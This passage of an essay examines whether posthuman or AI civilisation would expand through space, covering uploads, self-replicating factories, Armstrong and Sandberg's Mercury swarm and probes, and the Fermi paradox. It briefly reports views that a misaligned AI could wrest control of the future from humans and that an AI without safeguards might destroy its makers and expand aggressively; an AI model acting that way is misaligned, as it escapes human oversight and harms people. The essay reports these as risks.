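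AI might instead bring humans along by building computers in space and running uploaded people on them. An upload is easy to transport because its few petabytes can be sent as a signal. Kurzweil would probably count this as humanity expanding, even though AI would have designed and carried out the project.

Humans might instead be bystanders, or worse. Lifland and colleagues say that AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher share human aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. thezvi thinks it is unlikely but realistic that people could lose control over the future during 2027. A civilisation that grew out of that failure might still spread through space very fast, but without humans.

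## From Earth to the solar system and other stars

To expand beyond Earth, uploads, AI systems and people with bodies would all have to land machines, make more machines from local rock and sunlight, and send some of those further out. Uploads would be the easiest to transport, but somebody would have to build the computers they run on.

### Travelling as files

A human crew has to bring air, food and shielding. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that a ship carrying several couples, their life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. A stored upload would weigh almost nothing. DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, enough for about 57,000 uploads of 2 petabytes each, and researchers have stored a small file at two-thirds of that density. With the uploads switched off, the ship would need power only to steer and to check that the files were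 intact.

Once a computer is running at the destination, later uploads could be transmitted to it, but today's links are slow. In December 2023, NASA's laser link to the Psyche spacecraft carried 267 million bits a second over 31 million kilometres. At that rate, sending one upload's 1 to 3 petabytes would take one to three years, and Mars is never that close to Earth. The destination would also need chips, power and radiators for each upload that arrived, so the first cargo would have to be a factory to supply them.

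### Fifty-eight doublings

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that can build a full copy of itself from raw materials and energy. In 1980, NASA had a design for a lunar one, and the American researcher Robert Freitas designed a starship that could copy itself. Its replicating part weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly.

If a ship landed 1,000 tonnes of such machines on Mercury, and they turned rock into more machines until they had used up the planet's 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, their mass would grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁷, or about 58 doublings. The total time depends far more on how long each doubling takes than on the size of the first cargo, because a cargo a thousand times smaller would need only ten more doublings. The most direct estimates of the doubling time come from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar,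 2025), a rough research note from the institute Forethought.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 58 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Close to the fastest Davidson and Hadshar think possible | 13 months |
| 1 month | Hanson's economy of uploads | 5 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar, for early robot factories | 58 years |
| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots | 350 years |
| 20 years | Roughly the world economy today | 1,200 years |
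| 500 years | Freitas's starship | 29,000 years |

Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the world economy's doubling time at fifteen years, which would shorten 1,200 years to 870. The singularity alone therefore doesn't determine whether "soon after the singularity" means one year or a thousand.

Settling space doesn't require all of Mercury, though. A million uploads on today's chips would use 14 terawatts, which about 18 million tonnes of the mirrors described below could supply near Mercury's orbit. A 1,000-tonne cargo that doubled its mass every year would reach that size in fourteen years, not counting the chips and radiators.

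### How fast could factories double?

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates. Both assume today's machinery, with cheap and plentiful AI to run it.

One estimate of how fast industry could grow starts from factory output. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Building factories takes time, and the figure leaves out the cost of workers, but automated plants could run day and night and better management might cut the time by a factor of two to four. The final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

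The other estimate starts from one humanoid robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the pace would earn $240,000 a year and cost perhaps $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. That ignores the new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. They again arrive at about a year, though their conclusion says "a few years".

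The formula for building delays used earlier for the upload economy gives a similar answer. With a five-month payback, full reinvestment and no wear, the doubling time is about nine months if each new factory takes a year to build, and thirteen months if it takes two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to speed up, because industries usually get cheaper as they grow. They estimate from past industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the doubling time started at a year, halved after every three to five doublings and never fell below a week, all 58 doublings would take about seven to ten years instead of 58.

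This is the weakest part of their argument. Extended far enough, their most aggressive curve implies factories that copy themselves in less than a second. They instead base their limit on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But a fly doesn't have to make microchips, and it eats food that other organisms have already made. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

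Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, found that American output of fighter planes went from growing by a quarter each year to multiplying by 2.8 each year during the Second World War. Output was then doubling about every eight months, but this happened because a whole economy converted existing car plants, and it lasted only a few years. A yearly doubling of machines looks possible for a while, but nobody has seen anything close to 58 doublings in a row.

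### What machines cannot yet make for themselves

Robots already help build robots, but people still run the factories, make many of the parts and put up the buildings. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That would remove the need for human operators, but the robots would still have to be built.

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The tightest constraint on making more is the supply of precision reducers, small gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world's entire output of them would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's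 in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Denain and Rivière leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only once a great many capable robots are at work.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are measured in thousandths of a millimetre rather than millionths and making them doesn't require a clean room. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that any single robot could copy itself. They picture an array of factories that can copy itself only as a group, with machines making parts for machines that make other parts.

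On Earth, a factory network that made 99.99 percent of its own mass would work well, because it could buy the rest. On Mercury, the remaining 0.01 percent would come to 3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, about 300,000 times all the raw material that humanity extracts in a year and far too much to ship from Earth. The machines would have to make practically everything, including the chips that control them, before growth on this scale could begin. That seems a bigger obstacle than the doubling time, and no one has built even a small factory that can do this.

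### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg asked how hard it would be for humanity to start settling every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature can do and automate any task a person can perform, so they considered AI and self-replicating machines plausible within the next few thousand years. Their plan is fast once it starts, but they say little about when it could start.

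The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines dig up rock and launch it into space with electromagnetic catapults. Factories turn half of the material into mirrors that orbit the Sun, concentrate its light onto engines and beam the power back to Mercury to run more mining. Together the mirrors form a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light.

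Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into launching material, and that each load takes five years to become a working mirror. On these figures, the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, doing most of the digging in the last four years. The finished swarm would have an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres and could average half a millimetre thick.

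The work goes fast because a mirror quickly recovers the energy used to make it. By their figures, one square metre collects enough energy in under three days to launch and process the material for another. Nearly all of the 31 years is therefore spent waiting for loads of material, which take five years each. If each load took twenty years, the job would take more than a century.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the energy involved and assume that the machines digging up Mercury can keep up. During the last four years, those machines would have to move rock hundreds of millions of times faster than humanity now extracts raw materials. About 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, nine-tenths of the total energy, would go into processing or be lost. If most of that turned to heat on the planet in those four years, each square metre of Mercury would have to give off roughly twenty times as much energy as a square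 metre of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a worry but don't work out how much heat the machines would release.

Processing the rock in orbit would move much of the heat off the planet, and digging more slowly would spread it out. A smaller swarm would help even more. One with a thousandth of the mirrors could still supply the energy for the fastest launch plan in about 17 days and for the slowest in under nine months. So 31 years is better read as a lower limit for the whole job, which nobody would need to finish before setting out.

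Political problems would arise early. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block all the sunlight that now reaches Earth. Leaving a gap wide enough for the whole Sun to be visible from Earth would reduce the energy collected by only about one part in 70,000, but people on Earth would have to trust whoever controlled the mirrors. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim a planet as territory, but its drafters were probably not thinking about dismantling one. A country with self-replicating industry might not need other countries' permission. Davidson and Hadshar think the leader in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

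### Launching a probe

A rocket that has to speed itself up wastes most of its energy moving its own fuel, so Armstrong and Sandberg would leave the launcher at home. They suggest coilguns, rows of electromagnets that pull a probe along a track, and assume that half the energy ends up in the probe. At high speed, a probe's energy of motion is

energy = (γ − 1) × m × c²

where m is its mass, c is the speed of light, and γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²) grows as its speed v approaches c. At half the speed of light γ is about 1.155, so each kilogram carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, as much as 3.3 megatons of TNT.

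The probes in the slowest plan weigh 35 tonnes each, and launching one would use about as much energy as humanity now consumes in a year and a half. On arrival, the probe would carry as much energy as 116,000 megatons of TNT, so governments would have reason to treat the launcher as a weapon.

The length of the track is also a problem. Even if the magnets accelerated a probe at a million times Earth's gravity, it would need about 1.4 million kilometres of track to reach half the speed of light, nearly four times the distance to the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to push a probe without a long track.

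### Stopping at the other end

Nobody at the destination can slow down a probe that arrives at half the speed of light, so Armstrong and Sandberg give it a rocket. The fuel it needs grows exponentially with its speed, because the rocket also has to slow down the fuel it hasn't yet burned. Stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light takes a 31-tonne fission rocket, a 20-kilogram fusion rocket or a 79-gram antimatter rocket. Stopping it from 99 percent of the speed of light with fission would take a rocket heavier than Jupiter.

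They therefore match each kind of rocket to a speed it can manage, and then count how many galaxies lie within reach and how long the full swarm would need to launch a probe, with spares, to every one of them:

| Speed | Rocket for stopping | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Probes sent | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
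| 80% of light | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| 99% of light | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| 99% of light | None | 1 kilogram | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the paper's title refer to the fusion plan. Probes without a rocket would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies and takes far longer.

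All of these times depend on the 30-gram payload, which has to contain an AI, its tools and everything else needed to restart a civilisation. With Freitas's 500-tonne design, the launches would take the Sun's entire output for between 750 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg base the smaller payload on the acorn, which weighs as little as a gram and builds a large solar-powered factory for making more acorns. Acorns are evidence that small things can build big ones, but an acorn grows in soil, air and water that other living things have prepared, and it makes only oak trees. A payload on a bare asteroid would have to make mirrors, chips and coilguns.

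The fission rocket also rests on doubtful assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it uses 90 percent of the energy in its fuel, which they admit may be their least conservative assumption. At 50 percent, which they say reactor designs can already exceed, the same payload would need a rocket of about 3,400 tonnes. The full swarm could still launch all of these rockets in about two days. A harder problem is that a chain reaction needs nearly a kilogram of uranium even in the best arrangement, and about 50 kilograms in a plain sphere, so the rocket would stop working long before it had burned down to its last 30 grams.

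Armstrong and Sandberg mention other brakes but chose not to rely on them. One is a magnetic sail, which would push against the target galaxy's magnetic field. If such a brake worked, most of the fuel would be unnecessary. Stopping may therefore be easier than they assume, but nobody has tested any brake at these speeds.

### Copying, dust and wear

After landing, the payload would build its own swarm and send probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of probes to be enough to reach nearly every star, which leaves little room for errors to build up from one generation to the next. But a 30-gram machine would have to double about 83 times to match the mass of Mercury, with no one there to correct errors.

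A probe should be able to copy its instructions accurately, because a computer can compare each copy with the original and repair it. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) sees no fundamental barrier to protecting a probe's instructions from random mutation, though he mentions this only in passing. Copying the tools is harder. If each generation of machine tools were 1 percent less accurate than the last, errors would more than double after 83 generations. The machines would need to keep checking themselves against a standard that doesn't drift, such as the wavelength of a laser.

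Dust is dangerous because of the speed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive the equivalent of a grenade blast. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits that hard. They estimate how many such grains lie along the route and calculate the number of probes that must set out for one to arrive:

probes needed = e^(distance × frontal area of the probe × density of dangerous grains)

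For the furthest galaxies this gives about 31 probes each, which they round up to 40. But the number grows exponentially with the dust density, so if the density were ten times higher, it would be about 7 × 10¹⁴ for each galaxy. They say that reaching anything beyond our own small group of galaxies would then be problematic.

Slower probes are more likely to survive because only heavier grains can destroy them. However, the formula assumes a probe with a front of one square centimetre, and 35 tonnes of uranium that thin would make a rod about 18 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would hit far more grains and would need shielding, which Armstrong and Sandberg discuss but leave out of their calculation. Dust is also much denser inside galaxies than between them, so they accept that launching directly from the Sun may not be possible. The probes might first have to stop at bases a few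 thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). The six hours of sunlight would then supply only part of the energy needed.

The machines would also have to last. The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, were still sending data more than 45 years later, though with several instruments switched off. A flight to the nearest star at half the speed of light would take about eight and a half years, far less than that, but flights between groups of galaxies would take millions of years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, lists damage resistance, self-repair and spare craft as ways to survive such journeys, and thinks the journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Uploads could survive in storage only if something on board kept repairing it.

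### What exists in 2026

Parts of the technology this expansion would need already exist. A solar-powered spacecraft has orbited Mercury, and others have brought back samples from asteroids. Railguns have fired shells at about 2.5 kilometres a second, more than half the speed needed to leave Mercury. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put in.

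Making things from local materials on other worlds has barely begun. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air, but nobody has built a machine from lunar or Martian rock. Engineers can start on this now, and each improvement would be useful even before a factory could fully copy itself, since every part it made would be one less to launch from Earth.

The plan for reaching other stars rests almost entirely on theory. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached about 190 kilometres a second by falling towards the Sun. Half the speed of light is nearly 800 times faster. Physicists have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter, and each of the antimatter probes would need more than two kilograms. No one has built a fusion rocket or a general-purpose machine of any size that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method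 exploratory engineering. They look for designs that known physics allows, and say that estimating when anyone could build them is much harder.

### Where faster growth stops helping

Within the solar system, a fast-growing industry could expand quickly. A signal crosses it in minutes or hours and a spacecraft in months or years, so the pace would depend mainly on the factories' doubling time. If machines learned to make practically everything they need, and then doubled in number every year or so, large numbers of uploads could be living off Earth within a few decades. Either condition could fail, and with a doubling time of 20 years the expansion would take centuries.

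However fast an economy grew, the speed of light would limit its spread through space. By Ord's figures, the Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the Milky Way 4 × 10³⁷, so an economy that had captured all the Sun's light would need about 37 more doublings to use all the galaxy's. At one doubling a month, that growth would take three years. But light takes about 26,000 years to reach the galaxy's centre, and a probe at half that speed would take 52,000 years to get there and five million to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Kurzweil accepts that intelligence would spread slowly without short cuts through space. Even near the speed of light, the trip to the nearest star would take more than four years.

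Nothing leaving Earth today, not even light, can ever reach the most distant galaxies, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Ord calculates that the limit is now 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies are closer than that, fewer than 5 percent of those we can see.

Craft that kept up half the speed of light would get only half as far and reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg give 116 million for the same speed, about a twentieth as many. Most of the difference is because their probes coast and lose speed as space expands, whereas Ord's craft keep their engines running or stop along the way to get back up to speed. Ord also counts more galaxies in the same volume.

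The reachable universe is shrinking, but this gives almost no reason to leave soon. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach for good, or about one part in five billion of what is reachable. A million years' delay would lose about 0.02 percent, and a billion years' about 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, only our own group of some 55 galaxies would be within reach. In the Mercury example, doubling every 20 years instead of every year delays departure by about 1,100 years and loses some 3,400 galaxies out of 20 billion. Ord concludes that it would be worth waiting a year for even a one-in-five-billion improvement in a spacecraft's speed or its chance of a successful launch.

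These figures assume that dark energy, whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion, stays constant. Recent galaxy surveys have cast doubt on that. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) found compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, and one of its models strongly favours a future in which the universe might eventually collapse. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes such a collapse as a remote possibility, but quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced that the expansion may not be behaving as expected.

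The signal could be misleading. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a universe where dark energy was constant on average. The uneven spread of matter would have led one of them to infer that dark energy was changing. This shows that the error is possible, but not that it is likely.

Ord points out that if dark energy faded enough for the expansion of the universe to stop accelerating, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. If the universe instead collapsed, every civilisation would have limited time. Either change would take billions of years, far too long to affect the journey to Mercury or to the nearest stars.

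## Whether posthumans would expand, and what the silent sky suggests

People stopped walking on the Moon in 1972 because governments no longer wanted to pay for it. Posthumans with self-copying factories and fast probes might also choose to stay at home. Whether they expanded into space would depend on what they wanted, and on whether anyone could stop the few who wanted to leave. Older civilisations may already have faced such choices, so what we see in the sky is the only evidence of how they usually turn out.

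### Reasons to spread

Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give the example of a civilisation that wants as many happy minds as possible, which needs computers to run them. One that wants knowledge needs computers to find it and memory to store it. They note an exception for anything that has value only when a whole civilisation shares it, because signals take too long to reach distant colonies. Happiness isn't limited in this way, because someone in another galaxy can be happy even if nobody at home ever hears about it.

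Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying expansion into space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. That is enough to run 10³⁸ people at once. If each lives for a century, every second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even with biological bodies and only ten billion people around each star, the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

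Bostrom concludes from this that making expansion more likely matters more than hurrying it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculates that cutting the risk of never expanding by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. A year's delay therefore loses about a billionth of the potential value, which is on the same scale as Ord's estimate. People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to hurry, since today's people could die before the benefits arrive. The argument also depends on thinking it good to create extra happy people and on counting uploads as people.

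Hanson's argument doesn't depend on what most people want. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines settlers who differ in how eagerly they spread, and whom nobody can stop. Each settlement gathers resources for a while and then launches probes, most of which die on the way. The number that survive is

surviving probes = resources ÷ (cost of a probe × probes launched per survivor)

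Hanson argues that settlers at the very front of the wave must end up leaving one successor each. If they left more, some could launch their probes a little sooner, and send fewer, while still keeping up their numbers. Those settlers would pull ahead and become the new front. After enough generations, the settlers at the front would be those who use whatever resources it takes to place a single successor as far away and as soon as possible. They would also build very tough probes, because in his model a million probes that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

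This selection needs many generations to work. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars with long jumps like Armstrong and Sandberg's, which take very few generations. Selection may shape the distant descendants of the first uploads, but we can infer little from it about the first few decades, when a handful of governments, companies or copied people would make the decisions.

In the two cases of his model that Hanson could solve, settlers do best if they leave for the stars only after growth at home has slowed. On an eight-and-a-half-year flight to the nearest star, a probe that is 1 percent faster makes up for a month's delay. If the economy doubles every month, waiting a month doubles the budget for the probe, which should easily buy that 1 percent. Rapid growth is therefore a reason to delay interstellar travel, but not to stay on Earth, since growth at home would soon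 require the rest of the solar system.

### Reasons to stay

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković made the fullest case against expansion in *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008). He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays compact and perfects what it has. He argues that humans fill new territory because natural selection shaped them to do so. Uploads would have no genes to pass on and no children to protect from rivals, so he thinks it is inconsistent to explain human ambition by evolution and still expect uploads to have it.

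He also thinks a compact civilisation would have better uses for its effort. Stars turn less than 1 percent of their mass into energy, and he says the gravity of a dead star holds at least ten times as much energy. Simulated worlds are easier to reshape than real ones. Empires are expensive, and he judges that Spain and Portugal lost more than they gained from theirs. Settlers might destroy alien life, and an army built for conquest could turn on its own citizens.

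Ten years earlier, Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, had answered the point about motives. Crabgrass is common because plants that spread leave more descendants, not because it wants to obey a biological imperative. Selection would act in the same way on uploads who copied themselves, if the copies varied, even though they had no genes. Ćirković is right that uploads need not keep our particular desires, but he gives no reason why selection would stop working on whatever desires they had. Efficiency doesn't make resources less attractive either, because a civilisation that gets more out of each joule has more to gain from the next one.

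Ćirković's city-state would reach further than its name suggests, because he assumes that an advanced civilisation uses all the energy of its own planetary system and might bring in resources from nearby ones. A city-state around the Sun would therefore have a population far beyond Earth. That would be enough to support the singularity claim if "expansion" means growing settlements in the solar system.

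The American futurist John Smart considers expansion much less likely. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation turns towards "inner space", making its computers ever smaller and denser until it leaves our universe. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he still describes advanced intelligence as perhaps "developmentally-fated" to do this, and compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which passes through the same stages every time. According to Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he regards any civilisation that stays in ordinary space as a "developmental failure", and expects such failures to be very rare.

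Nobody has seen a civilisation develop in this way, so the case for its reliability rests entirely on the comparison. Biology also offers a less comforting comparison. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, note that a human body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells and that about 40 percent of people develop cancer. In those people, a line of cells has escaped the strong defences that bodies have evolved against runaway cells.

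Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, suggests that very advanced minds might not need technology if they already had immortality, perfect memory and unlimited thought. But uploads would get all of these from computers, which need power and repair.

Others think that posthumans, or humans before them, should choose not to expand. The American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement of space would make catastrophe more likely. Colonies could become hostile rivals, and anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The probe launchers described in the last section support his worry because they could also be used as weapons. His view conflicts with the hope that settlements in space would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Whether settlement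 would make humanity safer depends largely on how well the settlements would get along.

### Policing every exception

Hanson replies to all these reasons for staying that a few expanders are enough. Suppose a million independent groups each have a one-in-a-million chance of launching a self-copying probe. The chance that none launches one is only about 37 percent. If each group's chance is one in 100,000, it falls to about 0.005 percent. Olson adds that, if the technology works, expansion requires only one probe with good enough instructions. Civilisations that turned inward would then occupy a negligible part of the universe, and would do nothing to slow the rare ones that didn't.

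The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently and that nobody can stop them. In a mailing-list exchange with Robert Bradbury, who thought advanced life would want to be invisible, Hanson (2003) said that only unified control over the universe could override evolution in the long run. He wrote in *The Great Filter* that on one planet this would take a strong world government that regulated births, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas, and that was undemocratic enough to keep selection out of politics.

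That is a demanding list, but a ban on expansion might need less at first. Launch sites are few and conspicuous. Probes bound for other galaxies would need huge amounts of energy, so whoever controlled the power supply could block them. An upload society might also be less varied than ours. If most of its members were copies of a few dozen people chosen for obedience, a million groups would not make a million independent decisions. Hanson (2008) himself writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

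The ban becomes much harder to enforce once settlers have spread out. Watching every asteroid would require ships and bases throughout the solar system, which would itself be a form of expansion. Nobody could catch an interstellar probe with a year's head start at a large fraction of the speed of light. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that rules could still last after colonies lost touch if a civilisation fixed them before launch and built them into every colony. The rules would then have to survive copying for millions of years.

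So one society, good or bad, could probably stop humanity's expansion if it acted early, and the singularity claim would then fail. But to explain why nobody else has visibly expanded, *every* civilisation would have to stop its own expansion. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that even a mechanism that stopped 99 percent of civilisations would do little to explain an empty sky.

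### What astronomers have looked for

Any older civilisation would have had plenty of time to expand. Ćirković cites research estimating that the typical rocky planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. A probe travelling at half the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years, so a civilisation with that head start could have crossed it about 9,000 times.

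A civilisation that used most of a star's light would be hard to hide. Its machines would have to release that energy as heat, so the star would look dim in visible light and bright in infrared. Ćirković says that a truly efficient civilisation would be close to invisible, because light that escapes is waste. Efficiency would reduce stray light, but a civilisation can avoid giving off heat only by using little energy or storing it.

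According to Hanson, astronomers could say by the late 1990s that any civilisations around nearby stars blocked less than 1 percent of the stars' light. In 2024 Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars and picked out seven with more infrared light than it could easily explain. Radio observations published in 2025 showed a distant active galaxy almost directly behind one of the seven, which probably accounts for that star's excess.

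*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports that searches have found no strong evidence of any civilisation using energy on the scale of a whole galaxy. It adds that this doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly and use little power, and suggests searching for small objects, for example in detailed images of the Moon. In Hanson's colonisation model, a wave of settlers could even have passed already. Few would stay behind the front, so large regions could look empty and still have plenty of unused resources. But he predicts that the wave would leave debris, and fewer than expected of the places where settlers could have grown fastest.

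The searches are therefore much stronger evidence against civilisations that fill galaxies with solar collectors than against a few thousand quiet machines around each star.

### The Great Filter

Hanson calls whatever keeps the universe looking empty the Great Filter. He lists the steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with large brains, our present stage, and rapid expansion into space. Apparently none of the about 10²¹ stars in the visible universe has produced a civilisation that completed every step, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks.

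The filter could lie entirely behind us. Hanson estimates about nine hard steps in biology, plus the need to have a suitable planet and survive the present stage. If each of these eleven requirements cut the odds by a factor of 100, together they would cut them by a factor of 10²², enough to explain the silent sky.

We can't easily tell from the history of life on Earth which steps were hard. Hanson explains this with a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar almost always fails. When he succeeds, the last three locks take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes on average. The hardest lock takes about as long as one that is normally 100 times quicker, because otherwise the burglar would have run out of time. Similarly, life may have appeared early on Earth because it starts easily, or because planets where it started late never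 produced observers.

If part of the filter lies ahead, humanity is in more danger than it seems. Hanson therefore thinks finding life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news. It would show that an early step was easy, which leaves more of the filter for later steps.

A future filter could plausibly fall in the biological bottleneck, when everyone has a mortal body on one planet. Hanson says that, to be the filter, an ecological collapse would have to come before a civilisation could live as machines, "uploaded or artificial", and a devastating war would probably have to come before it spread across its solar system. On this view, the dangerous period lasts from the invention of powerful weapons until the first self-sufficient settlements elsewhere. But a filter at this stage need not kill anyone, since civilisations might live comfortably at home for millions of years if emulation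 never works and interstellar travel is too hard.

But disaster alone is a poor explanation for the silent sky. Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one civilisation in a million escapes ruin at our stage. Even then, if all 10²¹ stars had a civilisation like ours, 10¹⁵ would survive and be free to expand.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes a paper by the astronomer Michael Garrett that considers advanced AI as the filter. AI might well destroy its makers, but it would still remain. Olson points out that an AI built without enough safeguards might expand aggressively, because nothing in its goals would make it stop at the edge of the solar system. AI can explain the silence only if it reliably destroys civilisations and then does not spread itself.

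### Kurzweil's answer

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil concludes that the search for alien signals will fail because there is nobody to find. He estimates that a civilisation needs one or two centuries after inventing radio to command the power of a whole star. If millions of civilisations had arisen over billions of years, millions of them should have done this long ago. Since we see no sign of them, he says, humans are probably "in the lead".

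He considers whether aliens are here and hiding, but finds it odd that millions of civilisations would all make the same choice. He also suggests that advanced visitors would have no unmet material needs and would come only for knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with his own reason for expecting expansion, that an intelligence runs out of nearby matter and has to look further away.

Kurzweil's reasoning is valid, but so is the reverse inference. If many civilisations have existed and the sky is empty, then rapid expansion does not usually follow the invention of radio. Kurzweil chooses his conclusion because he is already confident about expansion, so he can't also count the silence as evidence for expansion.

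Kurzweil adds that somebody has to be first, and that only those who exist can notice their position. That explains why there is a first civilisation, but not why it would be ours. If millions arise, a randomly chosen one is very unlikely to be the first. His answer works if civilisations are so rare that hardly any others ever arise, or if early expanders prevent later ones from arising.

### How surprising is an empty sky?

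Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that civilisations may be very rare. People usually estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the share of planets where life begins, and how long civilisations last. They often use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little anyone knows.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate the effect by multiplying nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly picks each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21 percent of the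 time, because a few small factors can bring the expected number of civilisations far below 100.

They then combined published estimates, picking one at random for each factor. The median result was 100 civilisations in our galaxy, but there was a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

They think the published estimates greatly understate the uncertainty, especially about how often life begins. A protein that folded by trying shapes at random would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones with easy routes to the right shape. Nobody knows whether chemistry had comparable shortcuts before life existed, so the rate at which life begins is uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten.

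How much the empty sky lowers the chance that expansion is easy depends on how likely we were to be alone. Suppose someone gives even odds that expansion is easy, meaning that civilisations like ours usually go on to change their galaxies visibly. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that no older civilisation ever arose within view, and that otherwise there were thousands. The empty sky rules out the combination of thousands of civilisations and easy expansion, so the chance that expansion is easy falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the chance of being alone was 50 percent to begin with, the chance of easy expansion falls only to 33 percent, and if it was 90 percent, to 47 percent.

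The silence is thus a strong argument against rapid expansion only for someone already sure that the universe has produced many civilisations. That confidence is hard to justify when we know so little about the origin of life. The empty sky gives no reason to be optimistic about expansion, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that it gives no good reason to be pessimistic about humanity's survival.

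### Expanders we could not see coming

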